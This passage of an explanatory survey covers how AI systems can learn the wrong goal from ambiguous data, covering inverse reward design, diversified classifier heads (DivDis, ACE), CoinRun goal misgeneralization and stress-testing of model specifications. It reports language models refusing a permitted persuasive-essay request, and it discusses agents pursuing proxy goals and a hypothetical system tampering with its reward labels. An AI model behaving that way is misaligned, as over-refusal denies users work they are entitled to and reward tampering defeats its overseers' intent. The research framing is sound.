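Adding "made of steel" to the list would solve this case, because the hypotheses would then disagree about the decoy. But somebody has to think of it first, and that difficulty is why researchers wanted a system that asks. Adding hypotheses indiscriminately isn't a good substitute, since each one can require another question. Taylor and colleagues mention work by Beygelzimer and others in which a learner can ask for a counterexample to one of its hypotheses. A person who saw the rule "anything shaped like a tank" might think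 of a decoy and offer it. The person has to understand the hypothesis to do this, so Taylor and colleagues note that more complex systems may need more transparent hypotheses.

Li and colleagues left open the problem of learning without realizability, where even the best available hypothesis may have some error. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) studied this problem in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*. They proved that an efficient learner for this setting still leads to an efficient algorithm for reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards how to act. But they found that learning can be "substantially slower", even for simple problems.

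Taylor and colleagues note that, outside the exact, noiseless case, the number of labels needed for weighted sums may grow exponentially with the number of features. If it doubled with each feature, 30 features would need about a billion labels instead of 30. The learner can delete a hypothesis after one wrong output only if realizability holds, because otherwise even the best available hypothesis may sometimes be wrong.

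Even a fast agnostic method might not help much with the decoy. Tolerating a small error makes sense when a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, as when a straight line approximates a gentle curve, but the tank rule is right about most pictures and completely wrong about decoys.

Another response is to allow mistakes. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as roughly the special case where a wrong prediction incurs infinite loss and abstaining incurs finite loss. It doesn't assume realizability, and it limits the learner's regret, which is the difference between the learner's total loss and that of the best option in hindsight. It also describes a version of KWIK by Sayedi and others that still assumes realizability but allows a fixed number of mistakes.

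Regret is a weak protection when the right hypothesis is missing, because it compares the learner with hypotheses that are themselves wrong. According to *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016), a learner that never abstains can keep its mistakes over *T* rounds to *l* plus a term that grows roughly as √*T*, where *l* is the number of mistakes the best hypothesis makes. If the best hypothesis accepts all of 50 decoys, *l* is at least 50, so a learner that also accepts them all may still be within the bound.

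Taylor and colleagues suggest a system that would hold a single probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, instead of comparing separate hypotheses. It would be uncertain only about those answers. Useful guarantees might then require only that the distribution contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it is a mixture with at least one good component. That is still an assumption, and exact reasoning with such a distribution would be intractable.

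### Treating a reward function as evidence

The enumeration algorithm either keeps a hypothesis or deletes it, whereas a Bayesian system gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. Taylor and colleagues describe a tank classifier with a variable for how much light levels matter. If the data leave that variable uncertain, the classifier automatically becomes uncertain about pictures whose label depends on it. They add that the hard part is having the right variables.

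*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to hand-written reward functions. An engineer usually adjusts a reward function until a robot behaves well in the situations she has thought of. The paper's method treats the resulting function as evidence of what she wants rather than a definition of it. It assumes that the better the behaviour a reward function led to in the environment she had in mind, the more likely she was to choose it.

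Let *w* be the weights she really intends for features such as dirt, grass and lava, and let *v* be the weights she writes down. A robot that optimises *v* in the training environment will follow some route, and *f*(*v*) is the average amount of each feature along it. The probability that she writes *v* is then:

*P*(*v* | *w*) = exp(*β* *w* · *f*(*v*)) / *Z*(*w*)

The product *w* · *f*(*v*) is how good the robot's behaviour is by her real standards. The number *β* expresses how reliably she picks a good reward function. *Z*(*w*) is the total of the same exponential over all the reward functions she could have written, and it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule turns this round to give the probability of each possible intention:

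*P*(*w* | *v*) ∝ *P*(*w*) exp(*β* *w* · *f*(*v*)) / *Z*(*w*)

Suppose the training environment has no lava. Every possible route then contains zero lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the exponential and everywhere in *Z*(*w*). Whatever number she wrote for lava, the system's beliefs about the intended lava weight stay as they were before it saw her reward function. The system does learn something about the intended weights for dirt and grass, because those affect the route, but it remains uncertain about the things she had no occasion to test.

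Computing *Z*(*w*) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward function the engineer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations. In one, they summed over a random sample of reward functions. In another, they inferred her goal as if she had demonstrated the robot's training behaviour *β* times.

### What the robot does about the lava

Knowing that the lava weight is uncertain isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each dirt square costs 1 point, and the robot thinks that the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. It can take a shortcut over three squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour over eight squares of dirt:

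| Lava weight | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −8 |
| 0 | −3 | −8 |
| +10 | +7 | −8 |
| Average | −3 | −8 |
| Worst case | −13 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the shortcut, just as it would if it were certain that lava was harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, planning for the average reward is the same as planning with the average weights, so the uncertainty has no effect. Their robot instead chooses the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent also plans for a worst case, but among hypotheses about how the world works.

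The worst case depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. If the designers describe every action relative to standing still, standing still scores zero under all the weights, and the robot will move only if moving is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, and the average features of the training behaviour worked best in a preliminary test. They also found it more robust to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route.

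"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in simulated grid worlds by measuring how often a robot entered a lava square. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest condition, the robot had a feature that identified lava but had never needed it in training. A robot that took the written reward function literally often crossed the lava, while one that used inverse reward design avoided it.

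A second condition resembled the tank photographs. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The training behaviour couldn't show which sensor the engineer cared about. The robot that used inverse reward design headed for the target on which both sensors agreed, so it less often entered squares where they disagreed.

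In two harder conditions, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square, whose statistical pattern differed by terrain. When the researchers fitted the written reward function directly to those numbers, the method worked about as well as before. When they first used a classifier to sort each square into dirt, grass or target, every method did worse. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target. This is close to the decoy problem, because once lava has been labelled as the target, uncertainty about how much the engineer values lava can't affect the decision.

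These results come from small simulated worlds whose reward functions were weighted sums of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method can't be expected to work unless the system gives some prior probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward function. If their robot had perceived terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three would probably not have captured what the engineer wanted. The method also models the engineer's mistakes as random, though real designers may repeat the same mistake.

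### From avoiding to asking

A robot that avoids everything uncertain can also miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key next step.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added those questions. In its example, Alice adjusts the reward function of a flight-booking assistant until it picks a $7 nonstop flight. She would also pay $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to include this because the assistant never wrongly picks one during testing. Inverse reward design can represent the uncertainty about overnight flights but can't resolve it. The new method asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight.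 Neither flight is her favourite, but choosing the second shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated users, who answered 20 questions. Even when the questions were chosen at random and had a few options, the method generalised better to new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. The ordinary method learns only which behaviour is best in training, while the users' answers also show how they rank the other behaviours. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions, asked in batches, with cautious planning.

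Their experiments also show how a Bayesian system fails when its hypothesis class is wrong. They gave some simulated users reward functions in which features interacted, but had the system assume a plain weighted sum of features. The questions left the system nearly certain about the reward function, yet it still performed badly in new environments. A system that allowed for interactions did well, even though the questions used only plain weighted sums.

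The method still can't resolve the lava case. The user answers by comparing the behaviour each reward function would produce in the training environment, and if there is no lava there, every lava weight produces the same behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new environments to ask about. The system would then need some way to generate environments with lava before encountering any.

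### Guarantees that hold only for familiar inputs

Other methods also come with proofs about uncertainty, but the proofs cover a different situation. Conformal prediction, for example, outputs a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. A system using it would output "tank or no tank" for many ambiguous pictures, since it couldn't reach 95% otherwise.

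Taylor and colleagues give two reasons why this falls short. First, the guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the order of the examples carries no information, so a new example is no different in kind from the old ones. A picture of a tank in sunshine breaks this assumption if the training pictures, taken over two days, included none. Second, even one error might be too many. If 2% of all pictures show decoys, a system could be wrong about every decoy, right about everything else, and still be 98% accurate.

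Disagreement-based active learning is closer to KWIK. The University of Washington's *Lecture 14* describes a learner that keeps the hypotheses that fit the labels it has and finds the disagreement region, the set of inputs those hypotheses classify differently. The learner requests labels for points in that region and can ignore the rest. The usual analysis assumes all the examples are independent draws from one distribution and measures a hypothesis by its probability of error on that distribution.

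The number of labels needed depends partly on Hanneke's disagreement coefficient. For each fraction *r*, the definition considers all the hypotheses that differ from the correct one on at most a fraction *r* of inputs. The fraction of inputs on which at least one of them differs from the correct one is divided by *r*, and the coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all *r*. For a brightness cut-off, with brightness spread evenly, moving the cut-off by *r* in either direction affects a band of width 2*r*, so the coefficient is 2. This is low, so the learner can find the cut-off with few labels.

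In the tank example, a learner could satisfy this analysis's guarantee and still choose the wrong rule. The tank rule and the brightness rule never disagreed on the two days when the team took pictures, so the disagreement region had probability zero, and the learner could stop asking at once and choose the brightness rule. KWIK would still require the learner to ask when it received a photograph of a tank in sunshine, because KWIK allows an opponent to pick any input.

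Taylor and colleagues suggest that an active learner might still find the right question, by synthesising a picture of a tank in sunshine or finding one in a large unlabelled collection. But *Reliable prediction*, an article about predicting people's answers, warns that learners that choose their own questions may ask "weird" ones, like the grey fields of pixels that the brightness learner generated. Drawing questions from a realistic model of what people ask might prevent this. A KWIK learner avoids the problem because it asks only about inputs it receives. For a system that makes plans, those inputs would have to include the outcomes it is considering, or the question would come too late.

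### Goals that change from round to round

Recent theory has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated assistance games, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. In each round, the person has one of *N* possible preferences and takes an action. The machine sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which the machine observes.

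The preference can change every round and needn't follow any fixed distribution, so this setting assumes neither independent draws from one source nor a single correct hypothesis. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for both players. Over *T* rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the total reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as *T*^(3/4). If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of the person's actions to strategies for the machine, the shortfall grows only as √*T*. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/*e* unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

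If the best strategies would earn an average of 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average eventually approaches 0.57. This guarantee is useful for an assistant that helps with many small tasks, but it allows serious errors in individual rounds, which KWIK does not. The machine also sees the true reward after every round. In the decoy example, somebody would have to tell the system, without being asked, that it had just identified a balloon as a tank.

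The setting also still assumes realizability, because the person's preference is always one of the *N* on the list. Preferences can change, but the whole sequence has to be fixed before the first round, which excludes a person whose wishes change because of what the assistant has done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what a machine can learn if preferences may depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

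## Getting neural networks to produce rival interpretations

A KWIK learner compares the hypotheses on a list, but a neural network has no such list. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit the examples and produces a single function. That function answers every input, often confidently, even when the examples don't determine the answer.

Recent language models can be just as quick to settle on one rule. In the number game, a psychology experiment, people see a few numbers from an unknown set and judge whether another number is likely to belong to it. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only 2 of 11 participants thought that 41 was likely. *CogGym* (2026) put the same question to leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, ten times each. The models accepted 41 every time, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. The participants seem to have also considered a rival rule, such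 as "numbers in the teens and thirties". The researchers picked this case because it showed a large gap between people and models, so it doesn't show how often models settle on one rule.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, found that networks trained from different random starting weights differ too little for a comparison to reveal rival interpretations. D'Amour and colleagues had shown that such networks can behave differently on unusual tests. But in the 2022 paper's test problem, any of three input features could predict the label, and the independently trained networks all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three. Comparing them would not have revealed the three alternatives.

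### Training several heads to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, pushes the alternatives apart during training. In their running example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could sort them perfectly by animal and another by background. The method also needs a second, unlabelled set of pictures, some of which break the pattern, such as cows on sand. It then works as follows:

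1. The designers build a network with a shared body, which turns a picture into features, and several output layers called heads. Each head is a complete classifier.
2. Every head learns to give the correct label for every labelled picture.
3. On the unlabelled pictures, training penalises each pair of heads if one head's answers help to predict the other's.
4. A person labels the few pictures on which the heads differ most.
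5. The system keeps the head that got the most of those pictures right.

Steps 2 and 3 happen together, by minimising a single loss:

Loss = Σ fit(*i*) + *λ*₁ Σ MI(*i*, *j*) + *λ*₂ Σ balance(*i*)

The sums run over all heads *i* and all pairs of heads *i* and *j*. The first term, fit(*i*), is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is large when head *i* gives the correct label a low probability. MI(*i*, *j*) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures:

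MI(*i*, *j*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often head *i* outputs *a* while head *j* outputs *b*, *p*(*a*) is how often head *i* outputs *a* overall, and *p*(*b*) is how often head *j* outputs *b* overall. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the weight of each penalty.

It might seem simpler to reward the heads for disagreeing as often as possible. But a head could then copy the other one's rule and reverse every answer on the unlabelled pictures, without learning anything about animals. Suppose those pictures are divided equally between cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand:

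| Head 1 sorts by | Head 2 sorts by | Disagreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | 0% | 1 bit |
| Background | Background, with answers reversed | 100% | 1 bit |
| Background | Animal | 50% | 0 bits |

Only the last pair avoids the penalty. A head could also avoid it by outputting "cow" for every unlabelled picture, since a constant output carries no information. The term balance(*i*) prevents this by penalising a head whose overall proportions of "cow" and "camel" differ from those the designers expect.

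DivDis ranks pictures for labelling by the total difference between the heads' predictions. If one head gives a cow on sand a 95% chance of being a cow and the other gives it 5%, the difference is 0.9, and the picture goes near the top of the list. People can sometimes choose a head without labelling anything new, by looking at a heat map of the parts of a picture that each head relies on.

### What DivDis achieved

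Lee and colleagues tested the method on the collection of bird photographs that Tamkin's group also used. They removed all 240 mismatched birds from the training set, so that the background predicted the type of bird perfectly. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the one of the four combinations of bird and background that it handled worst. DivDis, with two heads, reached 82.4%, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%. Using extra labels to choose the better of those two networks raised accuracy only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background.

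DivDis needed few extra labels. It used 16 by default, and with only 4 it outperformed two methods that retrained a network on 128. In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and either half could be used to predict the label. When the two halves were no longer correlated, existing methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy. A single label was enough to identify the better head.

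DivDis also worked on a medical task with no artificial pairing. Given over 450,000 labelled images of tissue, it had to detect tumours in images from a hospital not in the labelled data. It reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods that used unlabelled images.

The results were weaker on a collection of celebrity faces in which some labelled pictures broke the misleading pattern. When researchers could tune both methods using labels for the misleading attribute, an older method reached 81.1% on the worst group, against 55.0% for DivDis. Without those labels, the older method fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%. DivDis is therefore most useful when people don't know which attribute is misleading.

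### Concept extrapolation and the HappyFaces test

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, developed a similar approach from a different starting point, Armstrong's interest in what happens to a goal when the concepts that define it break down, as in de Blanc's corridor. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he calls this breakdown "model splintering" and extending the concept beyond that point "concept extrapolation". An old concept sometimes has one clear successor, but temperature has at least two: the physical quantity defined through energy and entropy, and the feeling of hot or cold that neuroscience studies.

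Aligned AI turned the idea into a test for image classifiers. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a data set called HappyFaces, in which every picture shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always have "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without labels for the mixed pictures. A person can then say which classifier they wanted by labelling one smiling face marked "SAD".

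The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers. If both classifiers use only the word, and the test pictures are evenly divided among the four combinations, one scores 100% and the other 50%. Their average is 75%, so only a higher score shows that an algorithm has separated the two concepts.

Armstrong treats HappyFaces as a small model of a system that tampers with its own reward. Suppose a system earns reward for pictures labelled "happy" and later learns to edit the text on them. Until then, it had no reason to distinguish the facial expression from the word. Once it can write "HAPPY" on a picture of a miserable person, what it does depends on which of the two it is pursuing.

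But the test assumes how many concepts there are, which is a hard question. Armstrong acknowledges that "two" is a human judgement. He describes pictures of a zero above another zero, labelled "zero", and a one above another one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could equally use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. The unlabelled pictures determine which alternatives the algorithm can find. If many of them show a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits become the useful features to separate. If they include digits whose left and right halves have been swapped around, other features become useful instead.

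### When the concepts rarely come apart

The mix rate is the proportion of mixed pictures in the unlabelled data. DivDis implicitly assumes a mix rate of about 50%, because two balanced concepts are statistically independent only at that rate. At a mix rate of 10%, a correct pair of classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, has a mutual information of 0.53 bits, so the loss penalises it and pushes the heads towards some other pair of rules. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), developed at the same time, makes its classifiers disagree as much as possible, which suits a mix rate of 100%.

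Aligned AI's algorithm, ACE, lets designers adjust the assumption by choosing a minimum mix rate. Training then makes the heads disagree on only about that share of the unlabelled pictures. The company at first kept the algorithm proprietary, but *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) published the loss and noted that a patent was pending.

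Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled faces and the chosen minimum is 10%. The two heads can disagree in two ways, so the algorithm selects 50 pictures for each. For every picture, it multiplies the first head's probability of "happy" by the second head's probability of "sad", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.42. It takes the 50 pictures with the highest products and trains the first head to answer "happy" and the second to answer "sad" on them. It then does the same for 50 pictures with the answers swapped, and applies no disagreement penalty to the rest. In practice, it works through the data in small batches, selecting pictures from each one, and raises the target from zero to the chosen minimum. This can turn slight differences between the heads into two distinct rules.

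Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text data sets, with mix rates from 10% to 100%. At 10%, the version of ACE that assumed a minimum of 10% did best. At 50% and above, the version that assumed 50% did best, but it did poorly when the true rate was lower. DivDis and the method from *Agree to Disagree* each did best near a particular rate. Designers therefore still need some idea of how often the concepts give different labels, although Daniels and colleagues propose estimating this from the loss on held-out unlabeled data.

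They also applied ACE to a language-model task where measurements of an outcome may have been tampered with, as with the fake sandwich that registers as real on both the scale and the camera. ACE was competitive with existing methods, even though only those methods could learn from the untrusted measurements. Daniels and colleagues call this a positive early sign. Several of them work at universities, but Armstrong and Gorman co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check of the company's method.

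### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from rewards that are all correct. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which had earned exactly the same reward in training as getting the coin.

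In a related experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Its training was consistent with either goal, so whether the gem was the wrong choice depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things.

More varied training fixes the CoinRun failure. When Langosco's group placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents could learn to find coins anywhere even if training varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level. This is the same sort of remedy as varying the brightness of tank photographs, and it requires an engineer to have already noticed that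 the coin is always at the end of the level.

Aligned AI claims to have solved the problem without that kind of training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, where it received no rewards. From the recorded images, ACE produced two candidate reward functions. One gave a high score for reaching the right-hand end and the other for reaching the coin. A person could look at one typical high-scoring image for each and pick the correct one. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the question and maximised the average of the two functions. The company reported these results on 50,000 test levels:

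| Agent | Answer from a person | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Simple policy that keeps moving right | No | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | No | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | No | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | One choice between two images | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a four-fold improvement, based on each agent's margin over the simple policy, which was 3.63 points for the standard agent and 16.20 for ACE. The share of coins collected rose from 59% to 72%, so the best agent still missed more than a quarter of them. This is real progress on the problem of agents pursuing the wrong goal, but "solve" overstates the result.

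The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right goal, because both ACE agents had practised in the new kind of level and the standard agent had not. A fairer control would have given another agent the same practice with "go right" as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues report that their agent turned back for coins in levels where the standard agent kept jumping at the right-hand wall. This supports their account, but other researchers could not rerun the experiment from the paper because Armstrong and colleagues withheld the central algorithm.

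### What forced disagreement can miss

All these methods need unlabelled examples in which the concepts do not occur together. The team in the tank story would have needed some photographs of tanks in sunshine. A camera can supply those, but it is harder to find examples of outcomes that nobody has yet brought about, such as a world full of animatronic figures. Armstrong suggests that an AI system's model of the world could serve as the unlabelled data, but he tested the idea on pictures and games, where the data already existed.

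Later work tries to reduce this dependence. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) trains diverse classifiers without a separate unlabelled set. This method may help with ordinary training data, which usually contain a few odd cases, but the tank photographs contained no picture on which the two rules differed. *DIVERSE* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to find models that fit the data about equally well but make different predictions.

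Even when the heads disagree, the intended concept may not be among them. Lee and colleagues tried DivDis on images made of four smaller pictures (a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object), any of which predicted the label. With four heads, the best accuracy for each feature was 99.4%, 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4%, respectively. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best head for the object had barely learned to use it. The object was hard to recognise at that low resolution, and even the upper bound for it was 68.7%. But a person who meant the object could only have used extra labels to select the least bad of four wrong heads. This is another case of the decoy problem, because realizability fails.

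*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* examined several of these methods and found that their success depends on both the unlabelled data and the learning algorithm. The best algorithm for one set of unlabelled data was not necessarily the best for another, and choosing the second-best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on standard tests. Adding more heads to produce more hypotheses did not solve these problems in practice.

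Researchers therefore rely on the assumption that networks tend to divide the world roughly as people do. ACE, for example, favours boundaries that pass through sparsely populated regions of the network's internal representation, in the hope that human concepts have their boundaries there too. Armstrong makes a stronger conjecture, which he says he has not proven, about a system trained on videos of happy and sad people. The hypothesis that best fits its data is always that the videos themselves matter. But he thinks "real people being happy" would rank close behind for a system with a good model of the world, far ahead of something like stock prices. If so, a short list of rival goals would contain the right one.

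### Goals written in words

A written instruction can be as ambiguous as a set of examples. AI companies now train language models partly on specifications, long documents of principles and rules for the model's behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for ambiguous rules by treating finished models somewhat like the heads of a network. If several models trained on the same document respond very differently to a request, the document may not make clear what they should do.

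To find such requests, Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models then wrote requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will "definitely" halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also produced versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one value. In total, they had over 410,000 scenarios, and they analysed a more varied subset of about 300,000.

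Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and placed every model's response on it. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the models' positions on either of the two values, whichever was larger. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, if six models scored 5 and the other six scored 2, the disagreement would be 1.5. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

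Models from different companies follow different specifications, so their disagreement doesn't necessarily reveal an ambiguous rule. The more useful test involved five OpenAI models and OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification that was public at the time. Three language models acted as judges: Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five models being tested. They read the document and decided by majority vote whether each response complied. Each column below covers 1,000 scenarios:

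| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The middle row is weak evidence of a faulty document, because varied responses make it more likely that at least one will break even a clear rule. The bottom row is better evidence, because varied responses should also make it more likely that at least one complies, yet all five responses failed more often. In a separate comparison, all five failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and in 0.7% of those with the least. Most disagreements still left at least one acceptable response, so a high disagreement score is a reason to inspect a rule but doesn't prove the rule is broken.

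Zhang and colleagues read the flagged cases and found several kinds of fault in the document. The instruction to "assume best intentions" conflicted with safety restrictions when a risky request might have come from a legitimate researcher. The instruction to take an objective point of view gave little guidance on whether a company should charge less in poorer regions. One model emphasised fairness and another the market, and the judges faulted both for taking a side. In other cases the document was too coarse. All five models complied with it by refusing to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for a frightened user to protect themselves.

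The judges also disagreed with each other. Over 5,000 responses, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one response, a parent who had asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change was given one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the response because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet marked the omission as a violation of the rule on factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attributed most of them to different readings of the document rather than carelessness. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that unclear specifications also leave much to the discretion of the annotators and algorithms that rank a model's responses during training.

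Agreement between models can also hide a problem. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, because the document tells models to present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. Others could defend the refusal under the rule on factual accuracy, which would make it another ambiguous case. Either way, the disagreement score would have missed the problem, because models with similar training can all settle on the same reading, just as every network in an ensemble can learn the background.

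## Deciding which ambiguities are worth a question

A system that found every ambiguity in its data would have too many to ask about. The happy people in its training examples were all at some altitude and in some weather, and all had brains. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking its programmers about wind patterns and its second week asking about differences in elevation. The programmers have lost interest by the time it asks whether brains are necessary. The labels alone don't show that brains matter more than elevation, though people find this obvious.

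Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or looking for a compact rule that picks out the important ambiguities. Psychologists have a detailed model of how people learn this way, and there is a rule from decision theory for picking out the ambiguities.

### Which concepts a person would mean

People don't usually ask whether wind matters, because it never occurs to them that a teacher might mean "happy people in a light breeze". Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* modelled this kind of judgement using the number game, the experiment in which recent language models settled too quickly on odd numbers. Eight people saw one or more numbers that a hidden program accepted, and rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated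 powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0, even though "even numbers" fits those examples equally well.

Tenenbaum explains this with Bayes' rule, which multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of seeing these examples if the hypothesis is true. He assumes that the teacher picks examples at random from the concept. If a hypothesis *h* contains |*h*| numbers, the chance of picking any particular one is 1/|*h*|, so for *n* examples that all belong to *h*:

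*P*(examples | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

If any example falls outside *h*, the likelihood is zero. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Among hypotheses that fit, smaller ones have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, works through the case of 16, 8, 2 and 64, with numbers up to 100:

| Hypothesis | Size | Likelihood after 16 | Likelihood after all four |
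|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1/50 | 1/6,250,000 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1/6 | 1/1,296 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1/5 | 1/625 |

One example favours powers of two over even numbers by about 8 to 1, and four examples favour them by about 4,800 to 1. If the program accepted every even number, four examples that were all powers of two would be a suspicious coincidence.

The likelihood alone would favor the bottom row over powers of two by about 2 to 1. People reject the bottom row because it is contrived, which the model represents as a low prior probability. "Happy people in a light breeze" fails for the same reason. It might fit the examples slightly better than "happy people" does, but a system with a human-like prior would give it very little probability, and so wouldn't ask about wind.

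Tenenbaum's full model had 5,083 hypotheses and accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. Without the size principle, the figure fell to 74%.

The size principle is less helpful for teaching goals, because it depends on how the teacher picked the examples. If half of all the things that look like strawberries were plastic, ten real strawberries would favour "real strawberry" over "looks like a strawberry" by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If only one in a hundred were plastic, the same ten strawberries would favour it by 1.1 to 1. Convincing animatronic people don't exist yet, so no number of examples from today's world could favour real people over imitations.

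The principle can favour the wrong rule. The team in the tank story photographed all its tanks under cloud. If half of all tank pictures are dim, ten such photographs favour "tank in dim light" over "tank" by 1,024 to 1. This happens because the calculation wrongly treats one day's photographs as a random sample of tanks. Murphy contrasts random sampling with a case where somebody picks items first and labels them afterwards. Every hypothesis that fits the labels then has the same likelihood, and only the prior can favour one over another.

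For most labelled data, the system relies almost entirely on a human-like prior to identify which readings are plausible. But the prior can't determine whether the difference between those readings affects what the system is about to do.

### What an answer is worth

Value of information, which decision theorists developed in the 1960s, addresses that second point. It measures how much better a system expects to do after hearing an answer than by acting now. For a question *q* with possible answers *y*, and plans *a* with payoff *U*:

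VoI(*q*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *q*) · maxₐ E[*U*(*a*) | *y*] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*)]

The last term is the expected payoff of the best plan given what the system believes now. The sum weights the expected payoff of the best plan after each possible answer by the probability of that answer.

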